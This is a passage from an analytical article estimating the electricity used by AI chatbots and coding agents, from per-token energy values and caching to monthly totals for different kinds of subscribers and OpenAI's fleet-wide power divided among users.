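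Benchmarks of real servers also show that energy use rises steeply with input length. In the data that Oviedo and colleagues collected, the 405-billion-parameter Llama generated 3,662 tokens per second with 500-token inputs but only 370 with 20,000-token inputs. At the same server power and PUE as in the earlier example, their equation gives 1.3 Wh for a 2,000-token answer with the short input and 12.9 Wh with the long one. The study's headline results assume short inputs, so they don't apply to a subscriber who regularly uploads documents.

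Follow-up questions use less energy because the server can keep a document's cache for later messages. Epoch AI therefore counts the energy for a long input only once per conversation. Suppose a user uploads a 100,000-token report and asks ten questions about it. Processing the report afresh for each question would use about 400 Wh in total. With caching, the first question uses 40 Wh and the other nine use perhaps 3 Wh together, ignoring the energy needed to read the cache.

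That energy becomes the largest part of the total when an agent reads a long cache hundreds of times.

### How agents multiply the work

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The model outputs a request to read a file, and software on the user's computer opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. The software then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which generates the next step. Each step is a separate model call with a slightly longer input than the last. One user request can trigger from 5 to more than 50 calls, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, an accounting framework from the climate software company Watershed.

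*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main conversations involved 3,723 model calls and 0.99 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 94.8% were cache reads, which are text the model had already processed and was reusing, and only 0.4% were output. The total is so large because it counts the same text again every time a call reuses it.

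Cached text grew from an average of 70,000 tokens per call in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last tenth. Within a single task it grew by only a factor of 1.4, so most of it came from earlier tasks in the same session. A small question late in a long session may therefore use more energy than a harder one near the start. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task in a new session would have cut energy use by up to 60%. The actual saving would be smaller, since the agent would have to find some of the lost information again.

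*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much caching can reduce this energy use, based on an energy model fitted to measurements of 13 open models on H100 chips. A single agent request, with its much longer input, used 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. Caching removed 93% of the energy for processing the input but none of the energy for reading the cache while writing the output. The cached request still used 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one, and a task may involve dozens of such requests.

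The Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. The group took its workloads from public records of real conversations and coding sessions. For closed models, these ratios are more useful than the group's absolute estimates, because errors in a model's estimated energy per token partly cancel out in the ratio.

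### Energy by type of token

Estimating an agent's electricity use from its token log requires an energy value for each type of token. Watershed's *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes defaults for large cloud companies of 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, multiplied by a PUE of 1.10. For an unknown provider, it proposes 0.70 Wh and 2.1 Wh, with a PUE of 1.56. Together, these higher values roughly triple the estimate.

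Watershed's defaults for energy per input and output token are uncertain because they start from Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, and Google hasn't published the length of that prompt. Watershed assumes about 500 tokens, and that an output token uses three times as much energy as an input token. Its defaults are consistent with 375 input tokens and 125 output tokens, each group using 0.12 Wh. If the median prompt involved 1,000 tokens in the same proportions, both defaults would halve. Multiplying by PUE also seems to count cooling twice, since Google's figure already includes it, but this adds only about 10%.

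Still, the output default agrees fairly well with other evidence. The median from Oviedo and colleagues is about 1 Wh per 1,000 output tokens for ordinary answers and 0.8 Wh for long ones. The DeepSeek-R1 measurement on Blackwell chips is about 1.1 Wh, including the rest of the data centre.

Watershed's defaults have no separate value for cached input. Llopis-Garcia does give one, setting an uncached input token at 0.30 of an output token, close to Watershed's one-third, and a cached one at 0.05. His own formula converts everything to "effective" output tokens:

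*effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × uncached input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339*

The divisor is there because his benchmark's energy per output token already includes the energy of reading the inputs. Watershed's output default is meant to cover only writing, so it can be multiplied by the weights without the divisor. Cached tokens then use 0.05 × 0.96, or 0.048 Wh per 1,000.

The table applies these values to one agent step and to a chat message with 500 input tokens and a 300-token answer. The agent step's token counts come from a typical call in the engineer's log that Vartziotis and colleagues analysed.

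| Type of token | Wh per 1,000 | Chat message | Energy | Agent step | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 0.32 | 500 | 0.16 Wh | 804 | 0.26 Wh |
| Cached input | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 153,355 | 7.36 Wh |
| Output | 0.96 | 300 | 0.29 Wh | 389 | 0.37 Wh |
| Total before PUE | | | 0.45 Wh | | 7.99 Wh |
| Total with PUE of 1.10 | | | 0.49 Wh | | 8.8 Wh |

The agent step uses 18 times as much energy as the chat message, although the model writes only slightly more. Reading the cache accounts for 92% of the step's energy. Without caching, the step would use about 55 Wh. With the same values, each follow-up question in the example of the 100,000-token report uses about 5 Wh for reading the cache, so nine of them together use more than processing the report did.

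A fixed energy value per cached token is a simplification, because the model rereads the cache for every token it writes. The energy this takes depends on the length of the context multiplied by the length of the answer. In this step, 389 output tokens and a context of about 154,000 tokens require about 60 million look-ups. A step with the same context that wrote only 40 tokens would need about a tenth as many, but the table would still assign it 7.36 Wh.

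Vartziotis and colleagues model these look-ups directly and estimate 11.5 Wh for the same step. EcoLogits, a widely used tool that bases its estimates on output and ignores input, gives 0.71 Wh. The choice of method changes the estimate more than tenfold for agents but hardly matters for chat messages.

### Eight weeks of one person's agent use

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known attempt to measure agent use. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), he analysed his own use of Claude Code between 31 May and 25 July. The 1,138 prompts he typed led to over 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt. The calls processed 3.2 billion tokens, about 96% of them cache reads and 0.4% output.

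Hausfather estimates that this took about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is around 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times Google's median for a chat prompt. Multiplying his 1,138 prompts by the usual chat figures would have given 0.3 kWh. He used 3 kWh on an average day and 11 kWh on the heaviest, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis. An average American home uses less than three times that much in a day.

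The token counts come from logs, but the energy is an estimate. Hausfather converted tokens to watt-hours in three ways, using Watershed's defaults, per-token values that Simon Couch derived from Epoch AI's work, and estimates made from Anthropic's prices by a tool called claude-carbon. For his central estimate, he assumed that a cached token takes 10% of the energy of an uncached one, the same as the ratio of their prices, and he tested 1% and 25% as limits.

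It's possible to reproduce his range from rounded figures, using Watershed's defaults and treating everything other than cache reads and output as uncached input:

| Energy of a cached token, relative to an uncached one | Cache reads | Other input | Output | Total with PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 kWh | 37 kWh | 12 kWh | 65 kWh |
| 10% | 98 kWh | 37 kWh | 12 kWh | 162 kWh |
| 25% | 246 kWh | 37 kWh | 12 kWh | 324 kWh |

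The assumption about cached tokens accounts for nearly the whole range. Llopis-Garcia's weight corresponds to about 15%, which would give roughly 215 kWh. The similar results from the three methods only weakly support the central figure, because Couch and claude-carbon also set cached tokens at about 10%. An error in that ratio would shift all of them in the same direction.

Judging by the engineer's log in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, the true uncertainty seems wider than Hausfather's range. For the log's 0.99 billion tokens, EcoLogits gives about 10 kWh, and the model that counts cache look-ups gives about 250 kWh. Hausfather's central method would give 54 kWh. If Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens resembled the engineer's, the paper's two methods would put his use at roughly 30 or 800 kWh.

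Hausfather's method gives 170 kWh, which is a reasonable central guess for his use because it lies between the two extremes, but nobody has checked it against a meter. Neither extreme is a good central estimate. EcoLogits leaves out the reading that makes up most of an agent's work. The other model was fitted to requests with 500 input tokens, and the engineer's were hundreds of times longer. Vartziotis and colleagues place its results at or towards the high end of what is plausible. Their 250 kWh falls to 105 when they assume smaller models, and to 33 if reading the cache also takes only as much energy per bit as an H100 needs to stream data from memory.

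### Counting errors in the logs

Token counts are also easy to overstate. Claude Code logs each block of a response on a separate line, and every line repeats the token counts for the whole response. Adding up the lines would have overstated Hausfather's use by a factor of about 2.2, so he counted each message once. Claude, which he used for the analysis, also doubled the total in its first estimate because the log files were stored in two places. He noticed only because the numbers seemed too high. Together, the two errors would inflate the count more than fourfold.

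Logs can also leave tokens out. A coding agent sometimes hands part of a job to a subagent, a second copy of the assistant with its own conversation. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log recorded only each subagent's last model call, out of an average of 12.6. For 106 of these jobs, the main log recorded 6 million tokens, while the subagents' own logs recorded 60 million. Correcting for subagents raised the energy estimate by only 5%, because the engineer seldom used them and most of their calls went to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. The error could be much larger for someone who runs many subagents on a large model.

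### Why one heavy user is not a sample

Hausfather says that he uses AI tools more than most people, and that software engineers, researchers and data analysts like him are probably among the heaviest users. His median session used about 600 Wh, compared with about 41 Wh in Couch's estimate. Most of this difference comes from the number of tokens, which was around ten million in Hausfather's session and 592,000 in Couch's. The energy per token was nearly the same.

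The number of tokens can't explain every difference. The Climate Brink also cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives 459 Wh for an agent session of 100,000 tokens, which is more than 70 times Hausfather's figure per token. This may be because the calculator counts the text once, while Hausfather's logs count it again at each call. A session's "number of tokens" can mean either count, and the two aren't directly comparable.

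In the undated post *AI and Energy*, another heavy user reports a similar total. A month of daily work with Claude Code took nearly two billion tokens and about 100 kWh, counting only the chips. The post gives an uncertainty of a factor of three in either direction. It also uses Couch's values, so it doesn't independently confirm Hausfather's energy figure, but it shows that he isn't alone in using billions of tokens. The user had to move from Anthropic's Pro subscription to the more expensive Max plan to avoid the daily limits, so use on this scale may not fit within a basic subscription.

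These users also chose to measure their own usage, and people who do that probably use more than average. Their logs are good evidence that a subscriber can use around 100 kWh in a month, but hardly any evidence of how many subscribers do.

### Research features, images and video

Research features, which search the web and write a report, work much like agents. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's Deep Research certainly needs far more computation than a simple query, but gave no energy figure. Based on the token values above, a research task would use roughly 100 Wh if it made 20 model calls, each adding 5,000 tokens of web pages and writing 500 tokens. This assumes that the cache keeps everything from earlier calls, so the task reads 100,000 new tokens and about a million cached ones, and writes 10,000.

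With 40 such calls, it uses about 320 Wh, more than three times as much, because the model processes a longer history with each call. These sizes are illustrative, but the results fall within the range of 50 to 500 Wh that Watershed gives for an agent task with 5 to 50 calls to a leading model, according to The Climate Brink.

The same method doesn't work for images and video, which many systems generate by a different process. Oviedo and colleagues exclude them, noting that they use more energy than text. Llopis-Garcia excludes them because the benchmark he uses doesn't cover them. A subscriber who generates many images or videos will use more electricity than a count of text tokens suggests, but these studies don't show how much more.

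## From one query to one subscriber's month

A subscriber's monthly electricity use depends on how many tasks they give the chatbot, what kinds they are, and how much energy each one uses. OpenAI publishes message counts only for all its users combined, so we have to infer the number for a paying subscriber. Someone who only chats probably uses between a few watt-hours and a few kilowatt-hours a month. Most of that range comes from differences between people rather than uncertainty about data centres.

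### How many messages people send

The best usage data cover ChatGPT. By mid-2025, over 700 million people used it every week and sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 3.6 messages per user a day, or about 107 in a 30-day month.

Shortly before, Keegan had to guess the rate in *Here's how much power and water ChatGPT might be using per month*, and assumed that 500 million weekly users each sent 10 queries a week. At Altman's 0.34 Wh per query, the whole service would use 7.4 gigawatt-hours a month, or 15 Wh per user. The later counts imply 25 messages a week per user, which raises the average to 36 Wh a month.

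OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the number of users has since grown to more than 1 billion. The latest official count of daily messages is still 2.5 billion, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026). Dividing that older count by the new number of users would give 75 messages per user a month, which is too low if messages have grown along with users. The figure of 107 is dated, but its message and user counts come from the same period.

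A subscriber's first month may also be a poor guide to the rest of the year. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a sample of people who joined after October 2025 sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start.

Most of these messages are probably ordinary text questions, for which the energy estimates are best. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming, as National Review reported. However, the study covers only consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's newer dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), also leaves out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, so the data are weakest for the users who need the most electricity.

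### Why the average user is not a subscriber

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. When OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in February 2026, it had over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about 5.6% of the total, and over 9 million paying business users, Search Engine Land reported. The average of 107 messages mixes the two groups:

*average = paying share × subscribers' mean + free share × free users' mean*

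This equation has two unknowns, so the average alone isn't enough to work out how many messages subscribers send. They average about 290 a month if they send three times as many as free users, and about 710 if they send ten times as many. Subscribers presumably send more than free users, because higher limits are part of what they pay for, but both ratios are guesses.

The equation does set a ceiling on the average. If subscribers had sent every message that ChatGPT received, they would have averaged about 1,900 a month. This figure is approximate because it combines the message count from mid-2025 with the paying share from February 2026. Individuals can send far more, but an estimated average of 3,000 messages a month per subscriber is almost certainly too high.

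Not all subscribers pay $20 a month. At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that its $8 Go plan would grow 36-fold to 112 million users during the year and its $20 Plus plan would shrink by 80% to 9 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026). If millions of light users take up a cheap plan, the average subscriber's electricity use falls even though existing subscribers haven't changed their habits.

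### Default values for workplace accounts

Employers who buy chatbot accounts for their staff often know how many accounts they have but not how many tokens those accounts use. Llopis-Garcia proposes a default of 30 messages a month for each account used in the past 30 days. An employer who knows only how many accounts it has bought would assume 24 messages a month for each.

Both values come from British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. One study of 1,000 licences recorded 24 actions per licence a month. A larger trial of 20,000 licences found that people used 80% of them in a given 30 days. Dividing 24 by 0.8 gives 30 actions a month per licence in use.

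Llopis-Garcia offers two checks. Participants in the larger trial reported how often they used Copilot, and their answers imply 31 actions a month. Diaries kept by 300 people in the smaller study imply 20.6. He acknowledges that the two estimates near 30 aren't independent, because both use data from the larger trial. An action in office software also isn't quite the same as a message to a chatbot.

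He considers the default low for a chat assistant, and other evidence suggests it is much too low. The average ChatGPT user, usually on a free account, sent more than three times as many messages. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that six months after adoption, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. They therefore sent at least 13 a week, or about 56 a month, which is nearly twice the default.

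For heavy users, Llopis-Garcia uses a figure of 325 messages a month. This is the monthly equivalent of 75 messages a week, OpenAI's threshold for a "power user" of its enterprise product. It is the minimum for heavy use, not an average for heavy users.

### What reasoning does to the default

By default, Llopis-Garcia also assumes that 4.98% of messages use reasoning, the early-2025 figure from Claude's website. His alternative of 24% comes from Altman, who said in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, that 24% of daily Plus users were using reasoning models, compared with 7% of free users.

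The table applies these shares to Llopis-Garcia's standard chat message, which has 928 input tokens and 282 output tokens before reasoning. It uses his energy value for the largest class of models and his reasoning multiplier of 25.

| Share of messages with reasoning | Source of the share | Energy per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No reasoning | 0.37 Wh |
| 4.98% | Claude conversations, early 2025 | 0.59 Wh |
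| 7% | Free ChatGPT users, August 2025 | 0.68 Wh |
| 24% | ChatGPT Plus users, August 2025 | 1.43 Wh |
| 100% | Hypothetical | 4.80 Wh |

Using the Plus share instead of the early-2025 share multiplies the energy by 2.4. The Plus figure covers the right group for a $20 subscriber, but it counts users, not messages. Someone who asks one hard question and nine easy ones in a day could count as a reasoning user, although only a tenth of their messages needed reasoning.

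The share of messages that use reasoning is also hard to estimate for business users. In late 2025, 14% of ChatGPT Enterprise's monthly active users had never tried a reasoning model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI*. The other 86% had tried one at least once, but this tells us little about what share of their messages used reasoning.

### Why the median gives the wrong total

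Oviedo and colleagues calculate a mean of 0.73 Wh and a median of 0.31 Wh per query for a billion ordinary queries. A monthly total based on the median would therefore be less than half of one based on the mean.

Differences between individual queries account for a factor of about 1.8 in this gap. The researchers drew answer lengths from an exponential distribution, in which longer answers are increasingly rare. Its mean is 1.44 times its median, so if the median answer is 300 tokens, the mean is about 430. Differences between models, servers and buildings widen the gap further.

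The remaining factor, 1.31, covers electricity that the per-query figure leaves out. Oviedo and colleagues assumed that demand varies over the day between 50% and 100% of capacity, averaging 75%. A server draws 11.3 kW at full load and 2.7 kW when idle, so at 75% load it uses 81% as much energy as at full load, or 8% more per query. The researchers also added 10% each for networking and spare servers, and 1.08 × 1.10 × 1.10 is 1.31. The 10% for networking may be too high, since Google judged the network inside its data centres negligible for text. Without that 10%, the mean would be about 0.66 Wh.

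Even for someone who sends only a few messages, the mean energy per query is a better guide to a month's use than the median. If energy is proportional to answer length, the median query uses 69% of the mean. But for 30 queries drawn from the same distribution, the median total is 99% of 30 times the mean, because they usually include some long answers.

Long reasoning answers make the difference larger. If a tenth of queries are long, Oviedo and colleagues' mean rises to 1.7 Wh. Those long queries use about 60% of the electricity, but the median query is still an ordinary one. The researchers chose 10% because long queries then account for roughly half of all tokens, as they do in data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chatbot subscribers may have a different mix of queries.

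Llopis-Garcia's token counts are also medians, and he warns that they make an annual total too low. Using the means in his data for ordinary chat, 1,632 input tokens and 330 output tokens, would raise the energy by 46%. He keeps the medians partly because the inputs and outputs come from different datasets. But this is a better objection to adding medians than to adding means. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so the inputs and outputs can come from different datasets as long as those datasets describe similar users.

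The same problem affects the number of messages per person. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025) finds that workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee. If the counts follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, the mean is about 1.8 times the median. An employer who multiplies the median employee's count by the number of staff would then miss nearly half of the messages.

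### Four example months

For the first three months below, I multiplied a number of messages by an energy value per message from the evidence so far. The fourth scales Hausfather's eight weeks of coding-agent use to 30 days, which gives about 600 prompts at 150 Wh each. For comparison, an average American household uses around 29 kWh a day, according to Ostrovsky, or 870 kWh in 30 days. The last column assumes a laptop that draws 30 watts.

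| Month | Use | Energy each | Total | Share of household use | Equivalent laptop time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 short questions | 0.3 Wh | 0.009 kWh | 0.001% | 18 minutes |
| Regular | 900 ordinary messages | 0.73 Wh | 0.66 kWh | 0.08% | 22 hours |
| Heavy chat | 3,000 messages, a tenth of them long | 1.7 Wh | 5.1 kWh | 0.6% | 170 hours |
| Coding agent | 600 agent prompts | 150 Wh | 90 kWh | 10% | 3,000 hours |

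The light month uses a deliberately low energy value. At 0.73 Wh per message, it would still total only 0.022 kWh. The regular month has 30 messages a day, which is probably more than the average subscriber sends. With the 290 to 710 messages a month suggested earlier, it would total 0.2 to 0.5 kWh.

For these two users, the laptop probably uses more electricity than the data centre. An ordinary message uses about as much electricity as running the laptop for a minute and a half, and a person can spend longer than that writing the question and reading the answer. Using the laptop four hours a day would take 3.6 kWh a month, over five times the total for the regular month.

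The coding-agent user sends fewer prompts than the regular chat user but uses about 140 times as much electricity, enough to run four such laptops day and night. Hausfather's range for the energy of his tokens corresponds to roughly 40 to 180 kWh a month, so the total could be from about half to about twice the figure in the table.

Most people who use coding agents probably use them less than Hausfather does. Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of $150 to $250 per developer a month when they pay by the token. From this and the list price of a mid-tier model, Llopis-Garcia calculates that each developer uses 270 to 451 million tokens a month, with a midpoint of 361 million. Hausfather's logs imply about 1.7 billion tokens in 30 days, nearly five times the midpoint.

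Processing 361 million tokens a month takes about 30 kWh at the energy values used for the agent step in the previous section. Llopis-Garcia's values give 5 kWh for a mid-sized model and 18 kWh for one of the largest. He also cites OpenRouter data that imply at most 15.6 million tokens per developer a month, or just over 1 kWh at the previous section's values. The developer count probably includes many dormant accounts. Monthly electricity use for agents can therefore overlap with that for heavy chat, and 90 kWh is an example of intensive use.

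### Which assumptions matter most

Some of the assumptions behind these totals affect them much more than others. The table ranks each assumption by the ratio of the highest to the lowest result when only that assumption changes.

| Assumption | Alternatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Use of agents | None, or as much as in the coding-agent month | 140 |
| Number of messages | 30 or 3,000 | 100 |
| Long reasoning answers | None or all | 14 |
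| Size of the model | Llopis-Garcia's smallest or largest class | 12 |
| Length of the input | 500 or 20,000 tokens | 10 |
| Energy per query | Median or mean | 1.8 |
| Cooling and power losses | PUE of 1.05 or 1.40 | 1.3 |
| Idle machines and networking | Left out or included | 1.3 |

These ratios depend on how extreme the alternatives are. Hardly anyone uses long reasoning for every message, for example, and the ratio for input length comes from a benchmark with 2,000-token answers. But most reasonable changes to the alternatives would leave the order the same. A subscriber can find out how many messages they send and whether they use agents, and both affect the total far more than the efficiency of the building.

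Agents also account for most AI use at many workplaces. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Codex's share of the electricity was probably higher, because most of the energy agents use goes to rereading text, which output tokens don't count. An employer that counted only chat messages could miss more than half of its staff's use.

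Averages for businesses also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, companies in the top tenth for AI use generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical companies, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many. Even a default set the previous winter could be badly wrong for a company that has since adopted agents.

### What a subscriber could record

Logging a week of chatbot use would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the data-centre figures. The most useful entries are the heavy tasks: agent sessions, research reports, long documents and questions that trigger long reasoning. These are usually few enough to record every one.

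Suppose a week's log shows 140 ordinary messages at 0.73 Wh each, 15 long reasoning answers at 10 Wh each and one research report at 100 Wh. The total is about 350 Wh for the week, or 1.5 kWh for a 30-day month at the same rate. Miscounting the ordinary messages by 20% would change the total by only 6%, while leaving out the research report would lower it by 28%.

For ordinary messages, a sample of 100 answers is enough to estimate the average length. If answer lengths follow the exponential distribution that Oviedo and colleagues assume, the sample average will typically be within about 10% of the true mean. Dividing the word count by 0.75 gives an approximate token count for the visible text, but not for any hidden reasoning.

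The log should also record how long each conversation was, because the model receives the earlier turns again with every new message. In a sample of real chatbot conversations that Llopis-Garcia analysed, the total input was 6.4 times as long as the text that users had typed, and 10.8 times as long in conversations with more than one turn. However, caching lowers the energy that the repeated text requires.

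Coding agents can provide better data than a diary, since their logs record cached input, uncached input and output separately. Users still have to correct for the double counting and missing subagents described earlier. Some workplace products also export useful records. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise can see message counts by model family. Claude Enterprise reports all three types of token on its usage-based plan, but only usage credits on its seat-based plan. Microsoft's reports for Copilot count prompts and active days but don't identify the model, so an employer can't tell whether it was small or large.

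Even a perfect log leaves out the energy per token of the model that answered, which only the provider can measure. For ordinary chat, that could make the total wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the 1.5 kWh in the example could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.5 kWh. The upper figure is about half a percent of the American household's monthly use.

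## Dividing total electricity among users, and counting training

Dividing a service's total electricity among its users can give a much higher figure than adding up the electricity used by each chat. For OpenAI, the total works out to about 1.4 kWh a month per ChatGPT user, and ordinary chat messages probably account for only a small part of that.

### Where 2.9 Wh per query came from

The best-known top-down figure is from the early months of ChatGPT. De Vries (2023) argued in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Joule*, that researchers had paid too little attention to the energy used to run models. He cited a review in which 49 of 98 papers dealt with training and only 17 with inference.

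De Vries used an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Running day and night at 6.5 kW each, the servers would use 564 MWh a day. Dividing by 195 million requests a day gives 2.9 Wh per request.

This seemingly top-down estimate relies on a modeled number of servers; nobody had counted them or metered the 564 MWh. SemiAnalysis' *The inference cost of search disruption* describes a cost model built up from single queries, which produced a hardware cost of $694,444 a day and 0.36 cents per query. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 193 million queries a day, almost exactly the number de Vries divided by. SemiAnalysis had calculated the number of servers by multiplying what it assumed one query requires by an assumed number of queries, and de Vries' division largely undid that multiplication. The 2.9 Wh is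 therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about a single query.

Epoch AI lists those assumptions and considers most of them too high for later services:

| | Behind the 2.9 Wh | Epoch AI, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per query | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Input per query | 4,000 tokens | Short enough to ignore |
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
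| Power draw | Maximum | 70% of maximum |

The shorter answer and the smaller model lower the estimate by factors of 4 and 1.75. Together they account for a factor of seven, most of the tenfold gap between 2.9 and 0.3 Wh. The figure of 6.5 kW per server excludes cooling, which would raise the estimate.

Oviedo and colleagues also call the figure outdated and say it assumes no batching and no serving engine (the software that schedules requests on a server). The objection about batching is doubtful. If each server handled its share of 195 million requests, it finished one every 1.6 seconds. At 2,000 tokens per request, that is about 1,250 tokens per second. An A100 server couldn't generate a single user's answer nearly that fast, because it would have to fetch 175 billion parameters from memory for every token, so the assumed workload must have involved many users at once.

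The figure is best read as a rough estimate for long answers on early 2023 hardware. It does not apply to a short question to a 2025 or 2026 model.

### From gigawatts to users

Companies now disclose a little more, so it's possible to start from a real total. One gigawatt of continuous load uses about 730 GWh in an average month of 730 hours. Divided among a billion people, that is 0.73 kWh each. (The resemblance to the 0.73 Wh per ordinary message in earlier sections is a coincidence.)

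OpenAI's latest figure for its computing power is about 1.9 GW in 2025, up from 0.6 GW in 2024 and 0.2 GW in 2023. Its chief financial officer published these figures in January in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), an April memo to investors included the same 1.9 GW figure and a forecast of 30 GW by 2030.

Ostrovsky writes that ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, which gives 1.4 kWh per user a month. But the power figure is older than the user count. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*, by Palazzolo and Woo, reports that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025 and missed the target by seven months. The 900 million users in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, from early 2026, is a count closer in date to the power figure.

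| Computing power | Weekly users | Per user a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 GW, end of 2024 | 300 million, around the same time | 1.5 kWh |
| 1.9 GW, end of 2025 | 900 million, early 2026 | 1.5 kWh |
| 1.9 GW, end of 2025 | 1 billion, mid-2026 | 1.4 kWh |
| 5 to 6 GW, forecast for the end of 2026 | 1 billion, if the number doesn't grow | 3.7 to 4.4 kWh |

The last row uses third-party forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they are right, the average will have more than doubled in a year, even for a user whose habits haven't changed. All four rows divide by weekly users. More people use ChatGPT at least once a month than in any given week, so the true monthly average is somewhat lower.

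### What a gigawatt of computing power means

OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what its gigawatts measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that they refer to the peak power of the computing equipment, and a 10% chance that they cover the whole building. It also checks the total against the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, which implies nearly the same number of chips.

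If Epoch AI's main reading is right, the 1.4 kWh must be corrected for average draw and cooling. With an average draw of 70% and a PUE of 1.2, the corrections partly offset each other (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84), and the estimate falls to about 1.2 kWh.

The total probably excludes the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks counting them might make OpenAI's fleet up to about a quarter larger. Leaving them out is correct when calculating an average per ChatGPT user, because they serve people using Microsoft's products.

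### Why the total far exceeds ordinary chat

The average ChatGPT user sent about 107 messages a month in mid-2025. At 0.73 Wh each, these used 0.08 kWh, about one-fifteenth of the corrected average.

Research and training explain a large part of the difference. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, a larger share went to research.

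Inference alone still seems to use much more electricity than chat requires. The best comparison is for mid-2025, when users sent 2.5 billion messages a day. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate during the year, it had about 1.07 GW by then. Half of that capacity, with the same corrections for average draw and cooling, comes to 10.8 GWh a day for inference, or 4.3 Wh per message. The table compares the 10.8 GWh with three estimates of what the messages themselves used.

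| Estimate per message | Energy per message | 2.5 billion messages | Share of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's average | 0.34 Wh | 0.9 GWh | 8% |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary queries | 0.73 Wh | 1.8 GWh | 17% |
| Oviedo and colleagues, a tenth of them long | 1.7 Wh | 4.3 GWh | 39% |

Between 60% and 90% of the electricity for inference is left over. Some of it went to requests that developers' own software sends directly to the models. But a source quoted by Willison (2024) said that about 290,000 of the 350,000 A100-equivalent chips in OpenAI's inference cluster (83%) were running ChatGPT. If that share was still as high a year later, ChatGPT used 3.6 Wh per message, so most of the leftover electricity went to ChatGPT.

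Images, video, research reports and long documents could account for a good deal of it. Agents could too, though the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its coding model GPT-5-Codex had served over 40 trillion tokens in three weeks, which Llopis-Garcia converts to 1.9 trillion a day. OpenAI didn't say which tokens it counted. If nearly all were cached input, as in the engineer's log described earlier, they used about 0.1 GWh a day. If OpenAI counted only output tokens, they used about 2 GWh a day, more than all the ordinary chat in the table's middle row.

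The per-message estimates may also be too low, or much of the fleet may have been idle. Public data can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison does give a rough ceiling of 4 or 5 Wh for the average message in mid-2025, unless research took much less than half of the computing power.

### Idle machines

Llopis-Garcia estimates how much spare machines add to the energy of each query with a short formula:

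*idle uplift = 1 + p × (1 − U) ÷ U*

U is the share of time that machines spend serving, and p is an idle machine's power as a fraction of its power when serving. No provider discloses p. Llopis-Garcia assumes 0.30, which is close to the ratio of 0.24 for the server in Oviedo and colleagues' study (2.7 kW idle, 11.3 kW at full load).

The uplift is 1.10 when machines are in use 75% of the time, which matches Google's measurement for Gemini. It is 1.20 at 60% and 1.9 at 25%. Even a fleet that sat idle 90% of the time would have an uplift of 3.7, and it would draw far less than 70% of its peak power, which would reduce the total to be explained. Idle machines alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

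Google's 10% may be an underestimate, since it covers only spare machines assigned to the same model, not idle capacity elsewhere in the fleet. The figure could also be higher for a fast-growing company. Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to capacity years in advance, and that at times "capacity leads usage".

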